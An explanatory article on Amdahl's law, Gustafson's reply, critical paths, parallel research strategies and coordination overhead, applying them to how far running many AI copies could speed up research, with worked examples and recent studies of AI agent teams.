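# Amdahl's law and serial fractions as a limit on parallel AI labor

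## What does Amdahl's law say?

Amdahl's law is a formula from computer engineering for the most a job can speed up when only part of it gets faster. Gene Amdahl, who designed IBM's System/360 mainframes, made the argument behind it in 1967. The law's main consequence is that the whole job can never take less time than the part that stays at its old speed, however fast the rest becomes.

The law matters for AI because software is easy to copy. A company that has trained one AI system able to do research can run many copies of it in parallel, perhaps far more than the number of people it could hire. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it was already delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that, given enough computing power, the trend points to a system that designs its own successor. The law explains why a laboratory running a million AI researchers,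 each as good as a human one, might not make progress a million times faster.

Amdahl's law implies that if one percent of the laboratory's work consists of steps that researchers cannot divide among themselves, a million copies would finish about 100 times sooner than a single researcher, and two thousand copies would already finish about 95 times sooner. How much this should worry or reassure anyone depends on how large the indivisible share of research really is and what kind of steps make it up.

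### The argument of 1967

Amdahl made his argument in a debate at a computer conference in Atlantic City. IBM had asked him to compare a very fast single processor with Daniel Slotnick's proposed Illiac IV, in which one control unit would send the same instruction to many arithmetic units at once. Amdahl argued for the single processor.

Amdahl's evidence was a tally of the instructions that computers of the day executed in real production runs. About 40 percent went to what he called data management housekeeping, which means moving data and managing the system rather than calculating. That share had hardly changed in ten years. The housekeeping also looked sequential, so extra arithmetic units would not speed it up. Amdahl thought that a machine dedicated to a single purpose might halve the share but would almost certainly not cut it to a third. From this he concluded, as HPCwire's *Compilers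 and More* (2015) recounts, that parallel computing could gain a factor of between five and seven at most. Half of 40 percent is 20 percent, which allows a factor of 5, and a third of 40 percent is about 13 percent, which allows 7.5.

Amdahl also noted that physical problems of practical interest have irregular boundaries and uneven interiors, and he estimated that these reduce a parallel machine's performance by a factor of roughly three to ten. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

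Amdahl's published paper contains no equation, which is why Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, say he argued without one. His talk apparently did include one. In *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (2007), Amdahl recalled working out a formula for the occasion and showing it to the audience, but he neither published nor kept those figures. He wrote that nobody in the room challenged the formula, though some thought he had been stingy in considering only problems of which up to half could run in parallel. An obituary, HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a personal tribute* (2015), also places the formula on his slides, and says that Willis Ware printed it as "Amdahl's law" in a RAND Corporation report three years after the talk. *The Efficiency of Parallel Processing* (1983), in Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine, still credited the model to Ware.

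Amdahl never called it a law, and he interpreted it more narrowly than most later users. To him it was an upper limit for a computer with one control unit and many arithmetic units, running under the operating systems of the 1960s. According to the HPCwire tribute, he said he had never meant it for machines in which each processor follows its own instructions, and he later became enthusiastic about such machines. A million AI researchers, each pursuing its own task, look more like those machines than like the Illiac IV, which had a single control unit. The algebra still applies to any job that fits its assumptions.

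### Adding up the times

A project might take one researcher 100 days, with 10 days of work that can't be divided and 90 days of work that can be split evenly among any number of people. With 10 researchers, the divisible work takes 9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days. The speedup, which is the old completion time divided by the new one, is 100/19, or about 5.3.

To get the formula, set the old completion time to 1. Let s be the serial fraction, the share of that time spent on steps that workers cannot divide among themselves, and let N be the number of workers. The serial steps still take s. The rest took 1 − s and now takes (1 − s)/N. The new completion time is the sum of the two, so

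speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Juurlink and Meenderinck (2012) derive it in the same way in *Amdahl's law for predicting the future of multicores considered harmful*. As N grows, the term (1 − s)/N approaches zero, so the speedup approaches 1/s but never exceeds it.

| Serial fraction s | 10 workers | 1,000 workers | Unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
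| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

With a serial fraction of 50 percent, going from ten workers to a thousand makes the job about a tenth faster. With 1 percent, the same expansion makes it about ten times faster. The value of a large workforce therefore depends heavily on the serial fraction, which may be quite hard to measure, and the dependence gets stronger as workers are added. Los Alamos Science used calculus to show that when almost all the work runs in parallel, the effect on speedup of a small change in the parallel share grows with the square of the number of processors.

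For the laboratory with a million copies, the speedup is extremely sensitive to the serial fraction. If the serial fraction is exactly zero, the speedup is a million. If it is one in a million, about half a minute in a year, the speedup falls to half a million. At one in a thousand, it is about 1,000. Nobody is ever likely to know the serial fraction of AI research to one part in a million, so counting copies can't establish that a million of them would make research a million times faster.

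### Steps that nobody can split and steps that AI leaves alone

Nothing in the derivation requires that the faster part get faster through extra workers. A quicker machine would do as well, or a better method. Hill and Marty give the law in this general form. If a share p of the old completion time becomes k times faster, by whatever means, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

and as k grows without limit the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). Setting p to 1 − s and k to N recovers the version for parallel workers.

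The general form is more useful for thinking about AI, but its leftover share, 1 − p, is easy to confuse with the serial fraction. This leftover share is the unaccelerated fraction, the share of the old completion time spent on steps that a new tool or worker does not speed up, whether or not people could divide those steps. The serial fraction is the share spent on steps that workers cannot divide. Even when the two fractions are equal and limit the speedup equally, they can call for entirely different remedies.

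If a laboratory requires a human to read and sign every result before acting on it, the signing takes as long as before, however fast AI copies produce results, so it belongs to the unaccelerated fraction. But signing doesn't have to be sequential, because ten people can sign ten results at once. The laboratory can shorten this step by hiring more reviewers, requiring signatures only on the most important results, or letting an AI system do the checking.

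When the outcome of each experiment determines the design of the next, adding workers, whether human or artificial, does not help, because the fifth experiment has to wait for the result of the fourth. Such a chain of experiments belongs to the serial fraction. The laboratory can make each experiment quicker or use workers who think faster between experiments. It can also try to break the dependence, for instance by preparing a fifth experiment for each likely outcome of the fourth.

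Suppose that out of 100 days of work, 10 go to a chain of dependent experiments, 5 to one reviewer's signatures, and 85 to work that AI copies can divide freely, and that the signing and the experiments don't overlap. With unlimited copies, the 85 days shrink to almost nothing and 15 remain, a speedup of 6.7. Adding more copies can't raise that figure, but shortening the other 15 days can. Having ten reviewers instead of one would cut the signing to half a day and raise the speedup to 9.5. Keeping one reviewer but running the experiments twice as fast would raise it to 10. Both changes together would leave 5.5 days, a speedup of 18.

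A step can be both serial and unaccelerated. An example is a training run that must finish before anyone can plan the next one, and that takes the same number of days whoever is waiting for it. A faster worker can also speed up a serial step a great deal, though the step remains serial. In an example from chip design, Hill and Marty considered a chip with room for 1,024 small cores (processors) and a program of which 99 percent runs in parallel. Filling the chip with small cores gives a speedup of 91. Using part of that room for one large core that runs the serial part faster raises the speedup to as much as 531, under their assumption that a core's speed grows with the square root of the resources it uses.

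Amdahl's own example reflects the same confusion. Housekeeping limited the Illiac IV because only one control unit did it. Amdahl later heard of a network whose computers each had their own connection to input and output devices, so control and data movement also ran in parallel. The 40 percent was the share of the work that one kind of machine did not speed up, not a fixed property of the calculations. People can easily make a similar mistake about a research laboratory, where a step may look serial only because one person has always done it.

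### The critical path

The formula assumes that one part of a job can be divided perfectly among workers and the rest can't be divided at all. Real projects rarely split this cleanly, so it is more natural to describe them by listing the tasks and which other tasks each one must wait for.

Suppose a lab wants to test a new way of training a model. It has to write the training code (3 days), gather the data (4 days) and build the test that will score the model (2 days). None of these three tasks depends on another. The training run (5 days) needs the code and the data. Scoring (1 day) needs the trained model and the test. The write-up (2 days) needs the score. The tasks add up to 17 days of work for one person.

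The critical path is the longest chain of tasks in which each depends on the one before. Here it runs from gathering the data through training and scoring to the write-up, and takes 4 + 5 + 1 + 2 = 12 days. Two workers can finish the project in that time, and adding more can't shorten it. The speedup is at most 17/12, about 1.4, and the critical path's share of the total work, 12/17, corresponds to s in Amdahl's formula. Finishing the code a day early saves no time, because training can't start until the data is ready. Gathering the data in two days instead of four saves only one day, because training then can't start until the code is finished.

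Computer scientists call the total "work" and the length of the critical path "span". The University of Washington course text *Parallel Algorithm Analysis* defines work as the running time on one processor and span as the running time on an unlimited number of processors. The tutorial *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?* explains why no finite number of processors can finish in less time than the span. A machine with unlimited processors could imitate any smaller machine by leaving the extra processors idle, so the smaller machine can't be faster. The manual for OpenCilk, a programming system for parallel software, gives the example of a program with 25 pieces that together need 181 milliseconds of processor time. Intel's *Work and Span* uses the same example and gives its span as 68 milliseconds. The program can therefore run at most 2.7 times faster, however many processors of the same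 speed it uses, even though its diagram shows many branches running side by side.

The critical path limits how soon one project ends, but not how many projects a laboratory can run. Engineers distinguish latency, the time one job takes from start to finish, from throughput, the number of jobs finished per unit of time. One researcher working alone completes a training test every 17 days. Two thousand workers, two to a project, could complete a thousand different tests every 12 days if they had enough machines. This would increase throughput about 1,400 times and reduce latency by a factor of 1.4.

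Both figures are valid measures of how much faster the laboratory has become. The larger one applies if all thousand tests are worth doing and none depends on the others. If each test is worth designing only after the previous result is in, the laboratory is back to one useful result every 12 days, and most of its workforce is producing results that the laboratory would not have chosen to wait for.

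### What the law takes for granted

The formula rests on four assumptions:

- The job stays the same size however many workers there are. Juurlink and Meenderinck object, following the computer scientist John Gustafson, that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems.
- The shares are fixed. Workers do not find a new method that needs fewer serial steps, and the laboratory does not replace slow work with more of the fast kind.
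- The rest of the job divides perfectly, among any number of workers. Course notes from Indiana University give the simplest counterexample: adding two lists of 32 numbers is completely parallel, yet a machine with 64 processors leaves half of them idle.
- Coordination costs nothing. Los Alamos Science added a term for it, and found that if the cost keeps growing with the number of processors, the speedup reaches a peak and then falls.

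These assumptions bias the formula in different directions. It assumes that work divides perfectly and coordination takes no time, so a real team of N workers on a fixed job should achieve less speedup than it predicts. Assuming a fixed job and fixed shares can make the prediction too low, since a laboratory that hits a bottleneck will presumably reorganise its work around it. The law therefore gives an upper limit on the speedup for a given job done in a given way, but it is a poor forecast of what a laboratory would achieve after a few years of adapting.

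According to the Indiana notes, the old completion time should come from the best method for a single processor. The parallel program is often needlessly slow when run on one processor, so using it as the baseline makes any speedup look better than it is. The same mistake with AI would be to compare a thousand copies with one copy working through the thousand-copy procedure alone, when a lone researcher would have done the job differently and sooner.

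The serial and unaccelerated fractions in the formula are shares of the old completion time. A step that isn't accelerated takes up a growing share of the new time as the rest of the job shrinks, and its new share is its old share multiplied by the overall speedup. A step that took 5 percent of the old time takes 10 percent of the new time once the job runs twice as fast, and half of it at a speedup of 10. At a speedup of 20, it is all that remains. The ceiling implied by a reported percentage of researchers' time therefore depends on when the step was measured. A step measured at 50 percent after a tenfold speedup implies the same ceiling as one measured at 5 percent before any speedup, because the remaining factor of 2 brings the total to 20.

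The growing share also changes which steps are worth speeding up. Halving a step that takes 5 percent of the time saves only 2.5 percent at first, which few people would bother with. Once other improvements have made the job ten times faster, halving that step removes a quarter of the remaining time and raises the speedup from 10 to 13.3. Something similar may already be happening in software development. *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* (HotHardware, June 2026) reported that some people thought human review was becoming a bottleneck, and that Anthropic had begun to run an automated reviewer on every proposed change to its code.

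## What does Gustafson's reply change, and does it carry over to research?

In 1988, John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories replied to Amdahl that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, and he backed the reply with measurements that seemed to break Amdahl's law. His point carries over to AI research only in part, because it fits a laboratory that wants more results better than one that is waiting for a particular result.

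### A thousand processors at Sandia

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) described three physics programs running on 1,024 processors. He put their serial fractions at 0.4 to 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 200 down to 110. He reported speedups of 1,021 for a program that calculated stresses in a beam, 1,020 for a simulation of surface waves and 1,016 for a simulation of unstable fluid flow.

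The Sandia team reached these figures by giving the bigger machine bigger problems. Someone who simulates a fluid usually chooses a grid and a number of time steps that the computer can finish in an acceptable time, so a faster computer gets a finer grid. When the team doubled the number of unknowns in a simulation, it also doubled the number of processors. The parallel work grew almost exactly 1,024 times, while the serial steps, such as loading the program and reading and writing data, took about as long as before. Gustafson argued that hardly anyone outside academic research runs a problem of fixed size on different numbers of processors. He thought it more realistic to hold the running time constant and let the problem grow.

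*Development of Parallel Methods For a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988) gives the full account of the work, which won the team an award that the computer engineer Gordon Bell funded himself. Within days, major newspapers and the magazine *Science* ran stories suggesting that the team had disproved Amdahl's law, according to the NASA report *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988).

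### One law, two fractions

The team had not disproved it, and the algebra is short enough to check. Suppose the parallel machine runs for one unit of time and spends a share s′ of it on serial steps. All N processors are busy for the remaining 1 − s′. A single processor given the same enlarged problem would need s′ for the serial steps and N(1 − s′) for the rest, because it would have to do the work of all N processors by itself. Dividing its time by the parallel machine's time, which is 1, gives

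scaled speedup = s′ + N(1 − s′)

Gustafson credited this formula to his Sandia colleague Edwin Barsis, though most people now call it Gustafson's law. With 1,024 processors, it gives a speedup of 1,020 when s′ is 0.4 percent and 1,016 when s′ is 0.8 percent. The reported 1,021 would need an s′ of about 0.3 percent, slightly outside the range in Gustafson's paper. The single-processor run is hypothetical, and Gustafson's diagram labels it that way.

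Shi (1996) showed in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two formulas are the same formula with the serial share measured on different runs, even though Amdahl's levels off as N grows and Barsis's keeps rising in a straight line. Amdahl's s is the serial share of the time that one processor takes. Barsis's s′ is the serial share when N processors do the work, and it is larger because extra processors shorten the time for the parallel work but not the serial work.

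Shi's example is a program that takes 10 seconds on 10 processors, with 6 seconds of serial steps and 4 seconds in which all 10 processors work. One processor would need 6 + 4 × 10 = 46 seconds, so the speedup is 4.6. Barsis's formula, with s′ at 60 percent, gives 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.6. Amdahl's formula uses the serial share of the 46 seconds, 6/46 or about 13 percent, and gives 1/(0.13 + 0.87/10), which is also 4.6. Anyone who put the 60 percent into Amdahl's formula would get 1.6 and might think the speedup of 4.6 broke Amdahl's law.

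Shi thought that Gustafson's paper contained this mistake. Its serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8 percent were shares of the parallel running time. As shares of the single-processor time, they become 0.0004 to 0.0008 percent, and Amdahl's formula then predicts speedups of 1,020 to 1,016, which match the measured speedups. Amdahl's law still held, but the enlarged problems had far smaller serial fractions than anyone had expected of practical programs.

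The remaining dispute is over whether to hold the job or the running time fixed. If the owner of Shi's program replaces the 10 processors with 100, the same job takes 6.4 seconds, a speedup of 7.2, and no number of processors can bring it below 6 seconds. Alternatively, the owner can keep the running time at 10 seconds and enlarge the parallel work tenfold. One processor would need 406 seconds for the enlarged job, so the scaled speedup is 40.6. Both speedups describe the same machine, but the extra processors help an owner who wants a more detailed answer much more than one who wants the original answer, which arrives only 3.6 seconds sooner.

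Barsis's straight line depends on the job growing with the machine. If the job stays at its original size, s′ rises from 60 percent to 94 percent on the 100 processors, and the line bends into Amdahl's curve. Engineers call the fixed-job case strong scaling and the growing-job case weak scaling. Gustafson wanted people to measure speedup only by weak scaling, but as HPCwire pointed out, some users have problems that don't grow, and for them only strong scaling matters.

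Scaling the problem up with the machine can also lengthen the run. Solving n equations in n unknowns by the standard method takes memory proportional to n² and arithmetic proportional to n³. A machine with 100 times the processors and 100 times the memory can hold a problem with 10 times as many unknowns. That problem needs 1,000 times the arithmetic, so it takes 10 times as long even if the work divides perfectly among the processors.

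### Many problems at once

The easiest way to enlarge a research laboratory's job is to give it more problems. This probably works best in mathematics, since a proof needs no laboratory equipment and most open problems can be worked on at the same time.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. For nearly every result, a single AI agent answered a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cited Scientific American. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial service.

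If each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, one copy working nonstop would need about 500 days. Four thousand copies would need three hours, because no attempt has to wait for another. The real times may have been quite different, since OpenAI's figure measures computing rather than elapsed time, and the failed attempts may have used more or less computing than the successes. Still, this is very close to Gustafson's situation. Throughput can rise in proportion to the number of copies, as long as there are problems left to hand out and chips to run the copies on, but latency does not change.

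The number of manuscripts overstates how much mathematics has gained so far. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. They are therefore a selection from a much larger number of attempts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42 percent of the main results had proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to turn out correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the majority of results that had no Lean proof.

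Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release. One contained a sign error, and the other two used a construction that the error invalidated. So some results depended on others, even though the problems in the batch were mostly separate.

A formal proof doesn't remove the need for human readers either. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for an earlier OpenAI proof, on the equations of fluid motion, did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the code described a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted called the October release the start of a process,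 because people still needed time to understand the work and fit it into existing knowledge, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reported. Readers can divide the manuscripts among themselves, so this step belongs to the unaccelerated fraction, not the serial one. But the release did not bring more readers, and the output of mathematics that people have checked and understood has presumably grown far less than the output of manuscripts.

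The proof that Hansen's team examined was OpenAI's attempt at a single problem, Navier–Stokes, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI used a large swarm of agents on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that the solution took about 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took 17 more. The speedup can't be calculated without a time for one agent working alone. But even with thousands of agents available, the company had to wait several days for one hard answer.

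### Many attempts at one problem

A laboratory that cares about a single problem can still use extra copies by having each try a different approach. Suppose there are five approaches, each of which takes a year to try and has an independent 20 percent chance of success. All five fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so trying them at the same time gives about a 67 percent chance of an answer within the year. Trying them one after another gives the same chance, but the answer may take five years.

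Trying another thousand approaches with the same chances would make success practically certain, but the answer would still take a year because nobody knows whether an approach works until its trial ends. If some approaches are quicker than others, a wide search may find an answer sooner than the average trial takes, but never sooner than the quickest trial that can succeed.

The gain from this kind of width has a ceiling much like Amdahl's. If each attempt takes a time T and succeeds with probability p, and the laboratory runs N attempts at a time until one of them works, then

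average time to success = T / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

If each attempt takes time T and independently succeeds with probability p, the average time to a success is T/p when attempts run one at a time. It approaches T as the number of simultaneous attempts grows, so the speedup can't exceed 1/p. When p is 20 percent, that limit is 5, and running five attempts at a time already gives a speedup of 3.4. When p is 1 percent, the limit is 100, so a large team helps much more when every approach is unlikely to succeed.

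This calculation favors the copies, because it assumes an endless supply of equally good approaches that fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that the five approaches share an assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being false. If the assumption is false, they all fail. If it is true, each has an independent 40 percent chance of working. Each approach still has a 20 percent chance overall, but five together succeed only 46 percent of the time, and a thousand can't do better than 50 percent. Copies of one AI system might well share such assumptions, since they have the same training.

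The economist Richard Nelson studied a richer version of this problem at the RAND Corporation in the late 1950s. In real projects, a team can often abandon an approach after an early test, before spending most of the money. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), Nelson thought the case for parallel paths was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

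Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recounts an example from a 1961 article by Nelson in which an air force wants a new fighter. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each prototype has a 40 percent chance of testing as a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force builds several different prototypes at the same time, then completes a good one if any exists, or a poor one otherwise.

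| Prototypes built together | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 | 64% | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | 78% | $91 million | 46.5 months |
| 5 | 92% | $104 million | 42.3 months |
| 10 | 99% | $150 million | 40.2 months |

Nelson's comparison went up to five prototypes, and the last row applies his assumptions to ten. Building a second prototype saves seven months and $2 million, because it makes an expensive poor design less likely. Each further prototype saves time but raises the total cost. If each month of delay costs the air force $1 million, three prototypes are the best choice. However many prototypes it builds, the fighter takes at least 40 months, because even a good design needs 20 months of testing and then 20 months of further development. The largest possible speedup over a single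 prototype is therefore 58/40, or 1.45.

Frederic Scherer, an economist at Harvard, noticed that Nelson had compared parallel prototypes only with a single one and left out the option of building them one after another. An air force could test one design, drop it if it proved poor, and then test another. With up to three tries, this costs $80.4 million on average, which is less than any parallel plan, but takes 65.7 months. Three prototypes built together cost about $10 million more and save about 19 months.

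Trying several paths in parallel mostly means spending more money to finish sooner. Cheap AI labor reduces that expense, but only the part of each attempt that goes to labor. A prototype that requires $10 million in metal and test flights costs the same whoever designed it, and an AI experiment that needs a month on a thousand chips takes the same chip time whichever AI copy proposed it.

Paying for several approaches at once makes most sense when nobody can tell in advance which will work. During the atomic bomb project, American authorities backed five methods of producing fissile material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and continued four of them into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but they proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled the plant less than a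 year later.

Scherer also calculated how far an organisation should spread its attempts over time. In one of his cases, each attempt takes a year and has a 1 percent chance of success, and a success pays 25 times the cost of an attempt every year until year 25. If all attempts must happen in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66 percent chance of success. If the organisation can spread them over two years and stop at the first success, the most profitable plan allows up to 174 attempts and gives an 83 percent chance. The two-year plan earns substantially more, but spreading the attempts over three or four years adds little further profit.

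That result assumes nobody learns from a failed attempt. Scherer noted that the case for working in sequence gets stronger when failures improve the next attempt. If a thousand copies start on the same day, none of them starts with lessons from the others. The parallel plan regains some of the advantage if copies can share useful findings while they work.

Copies can also duplicate one another's work. Scherer simulated research projects as darts thrown at random at a board with 100 cells, each holding a different payoff. Out of 100 throws, about 36 on average landed in a cell that an earlier dart had hit, and these earned nothing. He warned that duplication would get worse if one organisation favoured certain broad approaches across its projects. A laboratory can avoid much of this by assigning each copy a different approach, but only if it knows enough about the approaches to tell them apart.

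### When more copies help

Gustafson's reply works best for a laboratory with many independent problems of comparable value, where the serial steps inside each project don't limit the laboratory's total output. The values need to be comparable because scaled speedup measures the amount of work done, not its worth. A laboratory with one researcher would presumably choose its best project first. Suppose the second-best project is worth half as much as the best, the third-best a third as much, and so on. A thousand copies can finish the top thousand projects in the time one copy takes to finish the best, but together those projects are worth only about 7.5 times as much as the best one. It is hard to say how quickly the value of research projects falls off in practice, and the rate probably differs a lot between fields. In mathematics, OpenAI found 372 groups of results worth publishing among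 some 4,000 problems, which suggests that there was a long list of worthwhile problems in that field.

Extra copies help much less with a single target whose steps depend on one another. Suppose a target needs five advances, and nobody can start on one before the previous one has succeeded. As before, each attempt takes a year and has a 20 percent chance of succeeding. A lone researcher would need 25 years on average. Unlimited copies could try so many approaches to each advance at once that one would almost certainly succeed within a year, cutting the total to five years.

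Thirty copies are enough to bring the average within three days of that limit, if they can find thirty independent approaches to each advance. A laboratory with a million copies could therefore pursue about thirty thousand such targets at once, but it would still reach none of them before the end of the fifth year.

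## Do teams of AI agents obey the law?

Amdahl's formula assumes that workers divide a job perfectly and never get in each other's way. Teams of AI agents (language models that write code, run it and act on the results) rarely manage either. In the experiments so far, the formula has worked fairly well as an upper limit when someone assigns the work in advance. Teams that organise themselves are often slower than a single agent.

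### Twenty subtasks and up to five agents

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues timed teams of one to five copies of the same model on three coding jobs: a library of mathematical functions, a program for analysing sales data and a program for drawing images. Each job had twenty subtasks, and each subtask was to write one short function in its own file. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

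The researchers set the serial fraction by deciding which functions depended on which. In the highly parallel version, two of the twenty subtasks formed a chain and the rest were independent. The chain had ten subtasks in the mixed version and sixteen in the highly serial one. If all subtasks took about equally long, the parallel shares were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Version | Subtasks in the chain | Amdahl's limit for five agents | Critical-path limit for five agents |
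|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 of 20 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 of 20 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 of 20 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The critical-path limit is higher because four agents can work on independent subtasks while the fifth works through the chain. Under Amdahl's formula, no other work happens during the serial steps. A team could therefore slightly exceed the Amdahl figure on these jobs.

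In the first experiment, a program assigned the subtasks before work began and gave each chain to a single agent. The speedups followed the order the formula predicts, largest on the highly parallel jobs, smaller on the mixed ones and close to nothing on the highly serial ones. Mieczkowski and colleagues report a typical speedup of 2.19 on the highly parallel jobs, apparently pooled across team sizes. Amdahl's limit averages about 2.7 over teams of two to five.

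GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of this shortfall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly below the limit, but this doesn't show that it reached the limit, because its response times varied so much that a moderate shortfall could have gone undetected.

Even with the work assigned in advance, agents lose time waiting. They work in rounds, and a new round starts only when the slowest agent has replied. Suppose a reply usually takes 10 seconds but has a one in ten chance of taking 20. A lone agent's rounds average 11 seconds. With five agents, the chance that at least one is slow rises to 41 percent, and the average round takes 14 seconds. With fifty agents, nearly every round takes 20 seconds. The measured median wait for the slowest agent was 3.9 seconds on mixed jobs and 1.7 seconds on highly parallel ones.

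Dividing the list of functions among agents may also save less time than it appears to, since a lone agent can write several functions in one reply. Extra agents use computing power even when idle. On the highly serial jobs, teams averaged a speedup of 1.13 over a lone agent but used 5.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

### When the agents choose their own work

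In the second experiment, the agents saw the same list of subtasks but had to claim them and coordinate by message. The median speedup fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical job took a self-organising team about 14 percent longer than a lone agent. Larger teams used more tokens but were no faster than smaller ones.

Agents edited the same file at the same time, rewrote files that a teammate had finished, and started on functions that depended on others not yet written. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the first subtask in the first round. One of them planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three. The median number of failed tests along the way was 19, compared with 4 when a program assigned the work.

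Self-organising teams also sent more messages and had more idle rounds, in which an agent talked but finished nothing. One Claude agent sent the same message, that it was still blocked, for thirteen rounds in a row. In a Gemini run on a mixed job, 45 percent of replies achieved nothing, and many offered help or congratulated the agent that was working through the chain.

These teams lost less time to slow members because idle agents could pick up unfinished work. The slowest agent finished a median of 1.4 seconds behind the average, compared with 2.6 seconds under fixed assignment. That saving was much too small to make up for the conflicts.

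The comparison probably makes self-organising teams look better than they are. When one of their runs hit a cap on the number of rounds, the researchers repeated it up to twice and left it out if it still failed. GPT-5.2 needed 60 retries and Claude needed 26, all in the self-organising condition.

In another respect, the comparison favours central organisation, because the work was divided by a program that already knew every dependency and spent no time planning. A human or AI manager would first have had to work out how to divide the work. The timings also depend on agents reporting honestly that they had finished, because the system did not check that the final code passed its tests.

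### How adding workers can slow a job

In Amdahl's formula, adding a worker never slows the job, so the formula can't explain a speedup below 1. Mieczkowski and colleagues open their paper with Frederick Brooks's observation in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need explanations from those who already know the work, and a larger team has more pairs of people who may have to talk. Five people form 10 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500.

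A new AI copy needs less time to get up to speed than a new human worker, because it starts with everything the model learned in training. It still has to read the code and find out what the team has decided.

Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, gives a formula that includes the cost of coordination. He calls it the Universal Scalability Law. With N workers,

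speedup = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

Here α is the serial fraction, and β measures the cost of keeping each pair of workers consistent with each other. If β is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's. It is easier to read as a completion time, with a lone worker's time set to 1:

time = (1 − α)/N + α + β(N − 1)

The first term is the divisible work, which shrinks as workers join. The second is the serial work, which stays the same. The third is coordination, which grows with every worker, and Gunther compares it to Brooks's law. The total is smallest when one more worker adds as much coordination as it removes divisible work, which happens at

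N = √((1 − α)/β)

Suppose a job would take one worker 100 days, with α at 5 percent and β at 0.1 percent. Each extra worker then adds a tenth of a day of coordination, and the fastest team has about 31 members.

| Workers | Divisible work (days) | Serial work (days) | Coordination (days) | Total (days) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 5 | 0.9 | 15.4 | 6.5 |
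| 31 | 3.1 | 5 | 3.0 | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5 | 9.9 | 15.9 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 99.9 | 105.0 | 0.95 |

Going from 31 workers to 100 delays the job by almost five days, and 1,000 workers finish later than one worker would. By Amdahl's formula, 1,000 workers would be 19.6 times as fast as one.

When coordination overhead per worker falls, the best team size grows only with the square root of the reduction, so a hundredfold cut makes the best team ten times larger. For the best team to have a million workers, β would have to be about one in a trillion. On a job that takes one worker a year, each extra worker could then add only about 30 microseconds of coordination time.

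Large organisations avoid this by not having everyone keep up with everyone else. With a thousand workers, a single coordinator replaces hundreds of thousands of possible conversations with one per worker. But if the coordinator deals with workers one after another, the time needed grows in proportion to their number, so adding workers eventually slows the job. Layers of coordinators scale much better. If each coordinator handles ten others, six layers cover a million workers, though information can get lost at every layer.

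### Which jobs gain from a team

A team can also be worth having if it does better work, even if it isn't faster. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a lone agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. One kind had a coordinator, one debated as equals, one did both, and in one the members worked separately until a final step combined their outputs. Each team had the same total token budget as the lone agent.

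| Task | Best team's success rate, relative to a lone agent | Worst team's success rate, relative to a lone agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

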